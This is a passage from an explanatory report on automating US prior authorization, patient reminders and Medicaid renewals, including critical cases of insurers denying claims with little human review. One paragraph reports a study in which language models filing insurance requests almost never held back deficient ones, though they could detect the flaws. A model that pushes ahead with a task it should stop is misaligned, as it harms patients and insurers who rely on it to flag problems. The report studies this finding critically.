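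The first problem is choosing H, because most of the harm from a wrongful denial falls on the patient, while the insurer saves the price of the injection. An insurer that counted only its own financial losses could set H at zero, and the rule would allow it to deny anything. If H includes the lasting harm from missed rehabilitation, say $50,000, the limit is 0.0008. To be reasonably sure that the share of low-scoring requests that qualify is below this limit, the insurer would need experts to review about 3,750 of them and find none that qualified.

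Often, p is also low only because the software couldn't find the evidence, such as therapy notes that never arrived. A reviewer can phone the clinic for the missing notes, a step that software skips when it denies requests on the score alone.

Finally, mistaken denials are harder to discover than mistaken approvals, so the insurer would have the least information about the most harmful errors. If an injection is wrongly approved, an auditor can check the claim and the chart the following year, but a wrongful denial may leave no trace beyond the patient's continuing pain unless the patient appeals, which few do.

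### How routing changes the reviewers' files

Even a good approve-only system changes the work of the people who review the requests it doesn't approve. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests, 90% meet the criteria. The software approves 70,000, and 1% of those approvals are wrong.

| | All requests | Approved by software | Left for reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meet the criteria | 90,000 | 69,300 | 20,700 |
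| Do not meet them | 10,000 | 700 | 9,300 |
| Total | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 |
| Share that meet them | 90% | 99% | 69% |

At the earlier prices, the insurer saves $2.8 million on reviews and loses $700,000 to wrong approvals. But these totals can hide poor decisions near the threshold. The 70,000 approvals could include a few thousand requests with a p of 0.90, each of which would have been worth reviewing.

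Reviewers now see only the requests that the software did not approve. About three in ten of these fail the criteria, up from one in ten before. Reviewers may start to assume that a request will fail, even though more than two thirds still qualify. There is little direct evidence for this effect. The closest support comes from Mello and colleagues, who worry that AI summaries give reviewers "preconceived notions" of the right answer.

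The presumption would have to be strong to cancel the benefit to patients. If reviewers wrongly denied 5% of qualifying requests before automation, they wrongly denied 4,500. At the same rate, they would now wrongly deny 1,035. Their error rate would have to rise to nearly 22% for wrongful denials to reach the earlier number.

Denials could still rise if the insurer changes how it uses its staff. The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026), by health economists, points out that companies could use the time AI saves to scrutinize the remaining requests more closely, which could increase denials. It adds that the little available evidence suggests insurers using AI in prior authorization deny more requests than those that don't.

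A higher denial rate among reviewed files does not by itself show that reviewers have become stricter. In the example, perfect reviewers applying the same standard as before would deny 31% of their files, up from 10%.

### Results of automatic approval

One of the best-documented approve-only systems uses no AI. *Automating prior authorization without AI* (Myshko, 2026) describes how the company Surescripts handles requests for drugs. When a doctor signs a prescription, the software pulls data from the health record and compares them with the criteria of the company that manages the patient's drug benefits. If the data meet the criteria, the software approves the request. If it can't verify the evidence, it marks the request "insufficient evidence" and returns it to the process the doctor's office used before.

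The system approves 34% of requests, in 18 seconds. Surescripts also reports that the denial rate was 11% lower, the appeal rate was 17% lower, and the share of requests that prescribers abandoned fell from 22% to 4%. These are the company's own figures, and the drugs and clinics in the program may differ from others. But the fall in abandonment is large, and it matters because abandoned requests are not counted as denials.

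The share of requests that software can approve depends on the drug and the record. A GLP-1 prescription goes through quickly for diabetes but less reliably for weight loss, where insurers' policies vary. Cleveland Clinic's *Automated data retrieval expedites prior authorization process* reports automatic approval for 27% of 1,567 prescriptions since April 2024. The clinic had to change its record system so that prescribers linked a diagnosis to each prescription.

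Software on the provider's side can also prevent denials. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* compared 2,403 radiation therapy requests that went through an automated platform with 4,148 earlier ones. The denial rate fell from 7.6% to 2.6%. Doctors' use of the major types of treatment didn't change significantly, which makes it less likely that the rate fell simply because they switched to treatments insurers prefer. But some of the fall could come from changes in insurers' policies between the two periods.

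Automation is less advanced for most medical procedures. Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026) reports that a new tool from Epic, which makes health record software, can show a doctor immediately whether a service needs authorization. It doesn't yet assemble or submit evidence of medical necessity.

Language models that file requests also often fail to hold back those they shouldn't submit. In *Hard to Halt*, Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026) had three models submit requests for genetic sequencing through a simulated insurer's website. Some of the 836 synthetic patient records had deficiencies that should have stopped the model from submitting the request. Gemini 3 Pro completed 95% of its tasks but almost never withheld a deficient request. When asked only to examine the records, the same model identified 91% of the problems. A system that relies on a model to hand over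 difficult cases should therefore have it check the records in a separate step, with fixed rules that block submission when it finds a problem.

### Exempting doctors with good records

Gold carding exempts doctors from prior authorization if an insurer has approved nearly all their past requests. It is a cruder form of approve-only automation because it relies on the doctor's record instead of evidence about the patient.

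Texas passed an early gold-card law in 2021. Providers needed a 90% approval rate for a given service over six months to qualify, and only 3% did, according to MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*. The law covers only state-regulated insurers, which have about a fifth of the Texas market. In Vermont, Cigna's *HB 960 Gold Carding Pilot* (2023) reported that none of the participating providers met its criteria.

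One reason is that many doctors request any single service only a few times. Texas requires at least five requests, and a doctor with exactly five needs all of them approved, since four out of five is 80%. If each request had an independent 90% chance of approval, that doctor would pass 59% of the time. After complaints to the Texas Legislature that the period was too short, a 2025 amendment lengthened it to a year. The amendment also counts requests to an insurer's affiliates and requires annual reports on exemptions.

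Under the threshold formula, whether the 90% rule is justified depends on the costs of a review and of a mistake. If a review costs $40, a 90% chance of qualifying justifies automatic approval only when a mistake costs less than $400. But a request also takes up time in the doctor's office. If the review and the office's time together cost $100 per request, 90% is exactly the right threshold for a $1,000 mistake.

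The WISeR pilot has adopted the idea too. Since July 2026, Cohere Health, which runs the pilot in Texas, has given qualifying doctors a one-year exemption from prior authorization and prepayment review. APMA's *CMS WISeR Model Introduces Gold Carding Exemptions in Texas* (2026) lists an approval rate of at least 90% among the conditions. Cohere checks eligibility every quarter, and its system automatically approves any request or claim from an exempt doctor, according to West's *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6* (2026).

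Ravi Gupta, a physician who studies prior authorization, told MDedge that large medical groups have more staff to get requests approved, so small practices may find it harder to qualify for an exemption. Gupta also warned that exempt doctors could become "more indiscriminate" in what they recommend. An insurer can check for this by auditing a sample of those doctors' cases after treatment, so that no patient has to wait.

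Gold carding also produces the case-mix effect in practice. As KFF notes, an insurer that exempts its most compliant doctors may report a lower approval rate, because only the other doctors still send requests.

### Routing messages and referrals

Clinics also route messages from patients, and the riskiest error is to treat an emergency as routine. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested 13 tools on 2,000 text messages from Medicaid patients in three states. Physicians found a hazard, such as a pregnancy complication or worsening drug use, in 165 of the messages. The goal for unsupervised use was to catch at least 80% of the hazards while leaving at least 80% of the harmless messages unflagged. No tool or combination of tools met it. When prompted to err toward escalation, GPT-5.5 caught 32% of the hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 30%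 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%.

Two arrangements met a looser goal, which allowed any number of false alarms as long as clinicians reviewed every flagged message.

| Per 1,000 messages | Sent to clinicians | Hazards missed | Hazards caught | Hazards a random selection of the same size would catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad first screen | 729 | 12 | 86% | 73% |
| Flags from at least two of 13 tools | 878 | 5 | 94% | 88% |

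These results look much weaker given the last column, which shows that about 4% of the messages clinicians never saw contained a hazard under either arrangement, compared with 8% of all messages. A clinic that let the screen close those messages would save some reading but miss real emergencies. It could safely use the flags to decide which messages to read first, as long as someone read the rest the same day. Newer models may do better, but a clinic would have to test them on its own patients' messages.

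Results can be better when the task is narrower. *Natural Language Processing in Nursing Practice for Clinical Reasoning and Workflow*, a review, describes software that screened appointment notes for safety concerns and cut the cases needing manual review from 4,215 to 705 a month. When the software detected a high risk, nurses phoned immediately.

Specialist referrals need a priority as well as a destination. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, had 23 language models sort 20 constructed referrals into five priority levels, each with a maximum wait, from one day for an emergency to 12 months for a routine case. The best models matched the consensus of four rheumatologists on 18 referrals. All four rheumatologists had picked the same level for only half of the referrals. Some models gave patients a lower priority than the experts did, which is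 more dangerous than giving them a higher one.

The more detailed of the two prompts instructed the models to choose the longest wait that would not endanger a patient's life or vital organs, and to be "ruthless" in ignoring pain. Under this rule, a patient with severe pain from osteoarthritis can wait a year even if the model follows the prompt accurately, so whoever writes the prompt is setting policy on who waits. A clinic short of specialists may have good reasons for such a rule.

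### When the wait is the refusal

A patient can lose care without receiving a denial. In an American Medical Association survey cited in Axios' *Health plans pledge to simplify pre-treatment reviews* (2025), more than eight in ten physicians said that problems with prior authorization had led patients to abandon treatment. The survey recorded doctors' impressions and did not count patients.

A queue that receives 600 files a week and clears 550 grows by 50 every week. If reviewers always take the highest scores first, the whole delay falls on the patients with the lowest scores, and some of their files may never be reviewed. Automatic approval can hide these waits. If software approves 70% of requests within seconds, the insurer's median response time is a few seconds even if everyone else waits a month. KFF found median response times of about a day for standard requests, yet in its July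 2025 poll, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years.

The patients left waiting in the queue are unlikely to be a random group. Suppose two patients have both completed six weeks of therapy. One had it at a large hospital with structured records, and the software approves the request at once. The other went to a small clinic that sends faxes, so the software can't find the dates and the request joins the queue. Mello and colleagues warn that outdated training data and missing information about patients' social circumstances can make models less accurate, particularly for historically marginalized patients. An insurer should compare waiting times between groups as well as approval rates, because approval rates won't show the delay if everyone in the queue is eventually approved.

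Training a model on past denials can also send people's requests to review. Suppose 98 of every 100 requests for a procedure meet the policy, but reviewers used to refuse one in ten of those by mistake. The insurer's files then show only 88 approvals in 100, and a model that reproduces them gives a typical request a p of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.96, the software sends all of these requests to reviewers, who may still be making the same mistake. Their decisions then become training data for the next model.

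Successful appeals can correct some of these records. KFF found that insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in managed Medicaid plans and 43% in the marketplace. But since patients rarely appeal, most mistaken denials would stay in the data labeled as correct. Past decisions can also be too lenient, like those of the Brazilian gatekeepers. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, propose building models on the judgments of expert panels that include patient representatives. This costs more than using old files, but it avoids treating the insurer's past decisions as the standard.

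### Speed and low-value care

Insurers argue that automation gets patients treated sooner. According to Myshko, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that the company processes about half of its electronic requests in real time. The company's pharmacy affiliate says its tool has cut approval times from more than eight hours to under 30 seconds. LaPointe (2026) reports in *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations* that in October, Amazon, Google, Meta and other employers also promised changes for the plans they fund themselves.

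The industry's target of 80% real-time approvals in 2027 covers only electronic approvals "with all needed clinical documentation", according to the insurers' own statement, AHIP's *Health plans take action to simplify prior authorization*. Requests with missing pages don't count toward the target, and neither do denials, however long they take. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that the pledge doesn't clearly define "real time" and rewards speed over careful review. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) found that, a year after the pledge, some insurers said they wouldn't carry out all of it.

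Approving requests faster wastes money if the care is useless. *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport* covers states with very heavy use of repeated, scheduled ambulance trips. After Medicare began to require authorization, trips and payments fell dramatically, with no sign of more emergency visits or unplanned hospital admissions, so much of the earlier use was probably unnecessary. A Texas insurers' group has testified that restricting prior authorization could raise premiums by 5.6% to 16.7%, though insurers have an interest in a high estimate.

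Requiring approval for the wrong service can do harm. *Association of Formulary Prior Authorization Policies With Buprenorphine-Naloxone Prescriptions* examined Medicare plans' approval rules for a drug that treats opioid addiction. Removing the requirement was associated with an estimated drop of about 24% in hospital admissions and 36% in emergency visits. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. Still, the two studies suggest that which services need approval matters more than how quickly requests are answered.

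Doctors can also adapt their paperwork to software that approves requests on paperwork alone. *Evaluation of Payer Policies to Reduce Low-Value Medical Device–Based Procedure Use* notes that after efforts to reduce inappropriate procedures to open the heart's arteries, hospitals coded more patients as having unstable angina, a condition that can justify the procedure. Some of the new codes may have been more accurate. But an insurer can't assume that p stays calibrated once doctors know which words lead to approval, so it needs to keep checking a random sample of automatic approvals against the full charts.

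### Limits for every queue

Every route needs a time limit, a person who takes over when the limit passes and a message at the end. An insurer might set limits like these, which would keep standard requests within the federal deadline of seven days:

| Where the request is | Limit | What happens when the limit passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic check | One minute | The request joins the ordinary review queue |
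| Waiting for a missing document | Two working days | A named employee phones the doctor's office |
| Clinical review | Three working days, or the same day if urgent | A senior physician takes the case |
| Software can't read the request or match it to a member | Same working day | Staff contact the sender |

The clock should start when the request first arrives and keep running when it moves between queues. Otherwise, a request could move back and forth between two queues for weeks without exceeding either queue's time limit.

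An insurer could also approve any request still open at the final deadline. That would give it a strong reason to hire enough reviewers, and it makes sense where a wrong approval costs little or a delay is dangerous. It makes less sense for a service with a record of abuse, like the ambulance trips, because a supplier could submit more requests than reviewers can handle and wait for the deadline. For those services, sending open requests to a senior physician is safer.

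Sending a request to a physician helps only if the physician judges it afresh. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses more complex requests without an AI-generated summary of the file and recommendation to deny.

Some requests get lost before anyone decides on them. A fax may fail to convert, or a question about missing notes may go to a clinic's old number. Because the request hasn't been denied, the patient gets no letter and has nothing to appeal. The insurer can catch these cases by checking every evening that the number of requests received so far equals the number approved, denied or withdrawn, plus the number still open with a named person responsible. If the numbers don't match, staff should find the missing requests the next morning and tell each patient and doctor the status of their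 request.

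## Reminders to patients, clinicians and staff

Some requests fail and some benefits lapse only because somebody misses a date. A clinic sends the therapy notes too late, a patient forgets an appointment, or a family never returns a renewal form. Reminder software is meant to prevent this, and a system that only sends messages is clearly assistive. But an organization can also act on its prediction of who will miss a date, or on its record of who didn't answer. The patient may then wait longer in a crowded waiting room or lose health coverage.

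### From a deadline to a message

An event or a deadline triggers a reminder. *Evaluating a Large-Scale Multi-Center Outreach Program for Appointment Booking and Patient Engagement* describes a call center that finds patients through their health records and the scheduling system. Staff phone people who missed an appointment, recently left the hospital, are overdue for cancer screening, or have an abnormal test result but no follow-up visit.

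Some systems predict which patients are likely to miss an appointment. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* covers an English hospital trust that bought a model from a US company and tuned it on about 18 months of its own data. The model scores each appointment from 0 to 1 using booking details and past attendance. The software sorts the scores into low, medium and high risk, and staff phone the high-risk patients first. The trust set the cut-offs partly to produce a suitable number of high-risk patients, so whether a patient is labelled high risk also depends on how many people staff have time to call.

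Next, someone chooses the wording and the channel, such as a text, an automated call, a call from staff or a letter. Finally, the system records what happened. Flagel (2026) argues in *Prediction without intervention* that health systems throw away almost all of these records. A patient who replies "I do not have transportation" needs a ride, and a second reminder won't help.

The same steps work for paperwork, but the message needs more detail. If therapy notes are missing from an authorization request, the reminder should go to the clinic that has them, list the missing pages and give the insurer's decision date. A patient with a denied request needs the reason for the denial, the appeal deadline and the address for sending the appeal. Prediction adds little here, because so few patients appeal that an insurer could remind everyone. An insurer saves money when a patient misses the deadline,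 so the doctor's office may be a more reliable sender.

Reminders to staff work best when they go to one person who can act on them, such as the nurse whose file reaches its seven-day limit tomorrow. Copying in the whole department adds to alert fatigue.

### What the trials found

Text reminders modestly increase attendance. Flagel cites a 2013 review of seven randomized trials with 5,841 participants, in which patients who received a text were 14% more likely to attend than those who received no reminder. The table shows larger or more recent trials. The last is from *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026), and the others are from Flagel's summary.

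| Setting and year of publication | Reminder | Number in trial | Missed appointments, comparison group | Missed appointments, reminder group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US health system, first clinic (2016) | One text or automated call | 8,804 | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Same system, second clinic (2016) | One text or automated call | 7,497 | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| 14 Israeli hospitals (2020) | Best of eight new wordings, compared with a generic text | 161,587 | 21.1% | 14.2% |
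| US primary care (2016) | Phone call to high-risk patients | 2,247 | 29.2% | 22.8% |
| US safety-net system (2023) | Phone call to high-risk patients | 5,840 | 36% | 33% |
| Zurich MRI department (2026) | Phone call to high-risk patients | 734 | 22.0% | 21.9% |

At the first US clinic, reminders prevented one missed appointment for every 100 patients, which is worthwhile for a message that costs almost nothing. Calls from staff cost more, so clinics tend to save them for patients with a high predicted risk. In the primary care trial, calls prevented one missed appointment for about every 16 patients.

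In the safety-net trial, run in a system that serves many low-income patients, the calls cut missed appointments among Black patients from 42% to 36%. This was twice the overall reduction, and it narrowed the gap between Black and white patients.

The Israeli trial suggests that changing only the wording of a reminder can reduce missed appointments as much as a phone call. The odds ratio that Flagel quotes implies a somewhat smaller effect than the raw percentages, with about 15.6% of patients missing their appointments after the reworded reminder rather than 14.2%, but that would still be a large improvement.

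In the Zurich trial, which ran for nine months in 2023, staff called 274 patients once each and did not reach 42% of them. Patients who answered missed 18.4% of their appointments, compared with 26.7% for those who didn't. The call may not explain this difference, because people who answer the phone may also be more likely to turn up. Together, the two groups had no better attendance than the patients nobody called.

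The Zurich model had also become less accurate. Its most predictive feature was a blank "reason for appointment" field, which became much rarer after the training data ended in 2021. High-risk patients in the comparison group missed 22% of their appointments, not far above the 16.6% average in the training data, so the calls went to people only slightly more likely than usual to miss an appointment. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of about six percentage points, close to what the US primary care trial found. Some comparison patients also came from days when nobody made calls, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

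Studies without a comparison group can look far more impressive than those with one. A clinic network in the United Arab Emirates reported that missed appointments fell by half after coordinators began contacting high-risk patients. But nobody knows what would have happened without the calls, and half of the study's authors had ties to the vendor.

It is still unclear how much predicting no-shows adds to the benefit of reminders. In *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu (2026) found that the fifth of visits with the highest predicted risk contained about 60% of the missed ones. A clinic that can call only one patient in five would reach three times as many future no-shows by calling those at highest risk as by choosing at random. But according to Flagel, no study has directly compared targeted reminders with untargeted ones. The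 patients at highest risk may also be the hardest to help with a reminder. A maternal health program in India used data from past calls to estimate which women's engagement a call would improve, and allocated its limited calls accordingly. In a field study of 23,003 women, this approach reduced drops in engagement by about 30% compared with the control group.

None of the trials in Flagel's summary, which draws on searches up to September 2026, tested a conversational AI that phones patients. Such a system could easily call an unanswered number five times, which the Zurich staff did not do. It might also offer a new appointment in the patient's own language. But patients may hang up on a machine more often than on a receptionist, so a clinic shouldn't assume AI calls would match the results of staff calls.

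### Calling the patient or double-booking the slot

A clinic that expects a patient to miss an appointment can phone the patient or book a second patient into the same slot. If the prediction is wrong, the call leaves the patient no worse off, but double-booking can leave both patients waiting for one doctor.

Suppose two patients are booked for the same 10:00 slot, and each has a 30% chance of not coming. The chance that exactly one arrives, as the clinic hopes, is 42%. The chance that neither arrives is 9%, and the chance that both arrive and one has to wait is 49%. Under the four-question test, the double-booking is decisional because it takes effect against the patients without anyone judging their cases.

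*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2022) explains that scheduling software puts the patients most likely to miss their appointments into overbooked slots or the slots right after them. This is efficient for the clinic as a whole, but at the large specialty clinic in the study, Black patients had a higher predicted chance of not coming, so those who did come waited longer than other patients.

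Even when a model's predictions are accurate overall, a Black patient who has never missed a visit may get a worse slot because of other details the model associates with absence. A long wait could also discourage the patient from returning, and a missed visit would raise the patient's no-show score further.

Samorani and colleagues propose that scheduling software should minimize the difference in waiting time between racial groups as well as keep costs low. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, calls this approach "race-aware" in *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems*. In tests on simulated and real data, the approach eliminated the disparity with no significant increase in scheduling cost. But the clinic needs to know patients' race to use it, which may raise legal objections. Removing race from the model, as the English trust's supplier did with ethnicity,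 would not necessarily reduce the disparity, because past attendance and other details can carry much of the same information.

Clinics can also choose not to overbook based on the score. One US academic health system rejected that use as unfair and tried targeted outreach instead. Its 12 clinics had 9% fewer missed appointments than the year before, although there was no comparison group. Flagel reports that the evidence for prediction-based overbooking is of very low certainty. Given the results of the safety-net trial, calling patients seems a better use of the score than overbooking.

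### Renewing Medicaid coverage

A missed Medicaid renewal can harm a patient much more than a missed appointment. States must regularly check whether each person still qualifies. They start with data they already have, such as wage records. If the data show the person is eligible, the state must renew the coverage without asking the person for anything, a process known as *ex parte* renewal. Otherwise, the state sends a form or asks for more information.

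If nobody returns the form, the state can end the coverage without finding that the person earns too much or has moved away. Officials call this a "procedural termination".

In 2023, many states' computer systems got this process wrong. Congress had barred states from ending Medicaid coverage during the pandemic, and enrollment had grown from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023, according to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people*. When the ban ended, states had to review everyone.

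Children can usually qualify at higher family incomes than adults. If wage records show that a son still qualifies but leave his mother's eligibility unclear, the state should renew the son at once and ask for information only about the mother. The faulty systems instead asked for information about the whole household, and if the mother didn't respond, both lost coverage. CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023), an August 30 letter to the states, told them that this violated federal rules and that they had to fix it immediately.

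By September 21, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the problem, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*. CMS estimated in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that the error had affected over 100,000 people, according to Becker's *HHS Medicaid coverage to be reinstated for 500,000 people improperly disenrolled*.

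The total leaves out some large states. Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023) notes that Texas wasn't included because it renewed almost no one automatically. The state had already ended coverage for 500,000 to 750,000 children. A state that hardly uses automatic renewal can therefore avoid errors in it while doing even more damage.

The systems, which needed no machine learning for this, applied a simple rule to the household when the law required them to apply it to each person. People affected by this mistake who did not respond then lost coverage by default.

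### Checking the work requirement

States now have a harder check to automate. From January 1, 2027, a 2025 law requires many adults aged 19 to 64 to show that they work, study or volunteer, unless they are exempt. The requirement applies mainly to the roughly 20 million people who gained coverage when states expanded Medicaid. Most of them will also have to renew every six months, according to NASDDDS's *CMS Guidance on 6 Month Redeterminations*, so any flaw in the process will affect them twice as often as with yearly renewals.

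A person can meet the requirement with 80 hours of work or community service a month, by studying at least half-time, or by earning at least the federal minimum wage times 80 hours. That is $580 a month at $7.25 an hour. CMS's *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), the federal rule, tells states how to check:

1. The state looks for proof in data that it has or should have, including payroll records, food-assistance files, college enrollment and the past 12 months of medical claims.
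2. It must look for every way the person could qualify. If it can't find enough working hours, it still has to check for schooling, illness and other exemptions before asking the person for anything.
3. If it still can't confirm that the person qualifies, it sends a notice and allows 30 days to respond.
4. Before ending coverage, it must give at least 10 days' notice and the right to a hearing.

A cleaner who earns $1,300 a month doesn't need a letter because the wage record is enough. A man with severe back pain who has been uninsured for years is much harder to identify. He may be exempt as "medically frail", but he has no recent claims to prove it because he couldn't afford to see a doctor. Even for someone with coverage, a new diagnosis may take weeks to appear in the claims data. The rule does let a claim count as evidence even if Medicaid refused to pay it, which makes sense because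 a claim for a real illness can be refused over a billing error.

States may accept the man's own statement until the end of 2027. From 2028, he can use a sworn statement only once during a continuous period of enrollment, and after that the state needs claims or documents. Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reports that at least six states are demanding documents from the start.

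States are spending millions of dollars on new eligibility systems and verification tools, according to Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026). CMS told the states in February 2026 that technology companies had pledged more than $600 million in free or discounted products. The agency is also building Emmy (Eligibility Made Easy), a service states can use to look up information relevant to the work requirement.

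Some states won't be ready for the Medicaid work requirement. On November 13, CMS offered states an optional grace period until June 30, 2027. States that use it still check everyone, but they don't refuse or end coverage solely because someone hasn't met the requirement. States have until December 11 to choose, and about a dozen had said by late November that they would use the grace period, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Iowa, whose requirement was due to start on December 1, declined. Nebraska, Montana and Arkansas had scheduled earlier starts, according to the National Council (2026).

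Food assistance gives some idea of what could go wrong. The same law extended that program's work requirement, and participation fell 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own difficulty implementing the new rules.

### When nobody answers

The federal rule is close to approve-only automation, because data alone can renew coverage but can't end it. Its weakness is that coverage still ends if the person doesn't respond to the 30-day notice, and the state may not know whether the notice arrived.

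Failing to answer a reminder is poor evidence that someone no longer qualifies. Georgetown CCF's *Breaking News CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023) reports that federal analysts projected 74% of the children losing Medicaid in the reviews after the pandemic freeze would still be eligible. An unanswered reminder should therefore never end an entitlement by itself. Staff should check whether the message arrived, try another channel and look at the data again. A named employee can then decide the case on evidence about the enrollee.

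Keeping people covered when they don't answer would cost the state money, because those who have moved away or found a job with insurance have little reason to reply. The state can limit this cost by ending coverage, after giving notice, when it has evidence such as a new address in another state or a higher wage. It would still pay for longer to cover some people who leave no such evidence. Once the grace period is over, federal law will also require states to remove people who don't show that they meet the requirement or are exempt from it. A state could still have staff confirm, before each termination, that the notice arrived and that the system checked that individual's data. The second check would have caught the 2023 error.

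Failed delivery is common enough to matter. In *Leveraging Text Messaging and Behavior Theory to Improve Colorectal Cancer Screening*, researchers excluded 10% of 5,337 patients at clinics in Texas and California because they had no valid mobile number or had opted out of texts. If a state with similar contact records sent 100,000 renewal notices only by text, about 10,000 people would not receive one.

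A reminder can fail to arrive even when the phone number is correct. *Looking under the hood of a hybrid two-way texting intervention* followed HIV patients in Malawi who should have received 606 reminders after missed visits. The system sent 468, and 349 arrived, or 58% of those due. Most of the undelivered messages expired before they reached the phone. If the log recorded only "sent", those patients would look as if they had ignored the clinic, so the system should record separately whether each message was due, sent, delivered and answered.

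Software can also miss a reply because of its language. A patient who gets a reminder in Spanish may reply in Spanish, but the software may recognize only "YES" and "NO" in English. The system should pass any reply it can't interpret to a person. Someone fluent in the language should check translated templates, since a wrong date could cause a family to lose its coverage. For Medicaid notices, CMS advises states to explain what they have already verified, what is still missing and how to get help. Medicaid rules also require states to accept answers online, by phone, by mail and in person.

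A reminder can also reveal a diagnosis if it names an HIV or addiction clinic, because a partner or an employer may see the text on a locked screen. Patients still need to know who is writing, if only to tell the message from a scam. A neutral sender name that the patient agreed to in advance, with the time of the visit and a number to call, is usually enough. Addiction treatment records have special federal protection, so a state that uses them to prove an exemption must control who can see them.

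Finally, people stop reading when they get too many messages. One group in the cancer screening study was due to receive 18 texts in six weeks, and a patient might get others from a pharmacy and an insurer at the same time. Each sender should stop once the patient has acted, and departments that share a phone list should also share a limit on messages. A patient who replies "STOP" to repeated texts about a screening test still needs to know if their health coverage is about to end, so the state should send that notice by another route.

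## Cases in which human review of denials was thin or disputed

When critics accuse an insurer of letting software deny care, the insurer usually replies that a doctor or nurse made the decision. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) note in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* that reports of AI-assisted blanket denials have increased in recent years, especially in Medicare Advantage, and have led to class actions and congressional investigations.

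Four cases have enough evidence to examine the human review of denials. Much of that evidence comes from leaked documents, former employees and lawsuits, and many of the allegations remain unproven.

### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is Cigna's system for reviewing claims for certain tests and procedures that patients have already had. The software checks the codes on each claim against Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. Cigna pays the claim if the codes match the list, and otherwise adds it to a batch of denials for a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign.

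Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) investigated Cigna's system for denying claims for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. A former Cigna doctor told them that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds. According to company records they obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

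At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 50,000 hours, or about 145 doctors working full time for the same two months. A simple claim may need less than ten minutes, but even one minute each would take 5,000 hours. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have read more than a small share of the files. The 1.2-second figure doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

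Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool without AI, that it covers inexpensive tests, and that most claims it checks are paid automatically. The company also said that nobody goes without care because of PxDx, since the review happens after treatment.

A doctor's signature adds little when a mismatch is only a billing error, and Medicare's coding edits deny such claims without a doctor's review. But Cigna denied claims on grounds of medical necessity, which depends on the patient. A doctor may order a vitamin D test because of old fractures that appear in the chart but not on the claim. By the time the claim is denied, the patient has had the test and may have to pay for it.

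Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. The plan documents said that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and the judge found it plausible that signing off on the software's results broke that promise, though the patients still have to prove it.

### Bulk denials at UMR

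UMR, a company owned by UnitedHealthcare, administers health plans that employers pay for themselves. The US Labor Department, which oversees such plans, sued UMR in 2023, alleging that it denied emergency room claims solely because of their diagnosis codes and denied urine drug test claims in bulk without determining whether any patient needed the test. If the allegations are true, no person reviewed these claims, even nominally, before UMR first denied them.

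A diagnosis code is a poor basis for denying a claim for emergency care. The legal standard is whether a sensible person with the patient's symptoms would have thought they were having an emergency. Someone who arrives with chest pain and turns out to have indigestion meets that standard, but the final code may record only the indigestion. Neither software nor a doctor can apply the standard using only that code.

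UMR disputed the allegations and later settled for about $20 million, so no court decided whether they were true. Employers, not UMR, would have paid these claims, so an administrator can deny claims in bulk even when it doesn't keep the savings.

### When a predicted length of stay became a target

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with records of earlier patients. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020 and which manages this kind of care for Medicare Advantage plans. A care coordinator at naviHealth follows the patient's progress with the estimate at hand. If the coordinator thinks coverage should end, the file goes to a physician, who makes the formal decision to deny further days.

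*UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Ross and Herman, 2023), published by the health news site STAT, describes the coordinators' work. According to internal documents and former employees, managers set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later narrowed it to 1%. Employees who strayed from the target risked discipline.

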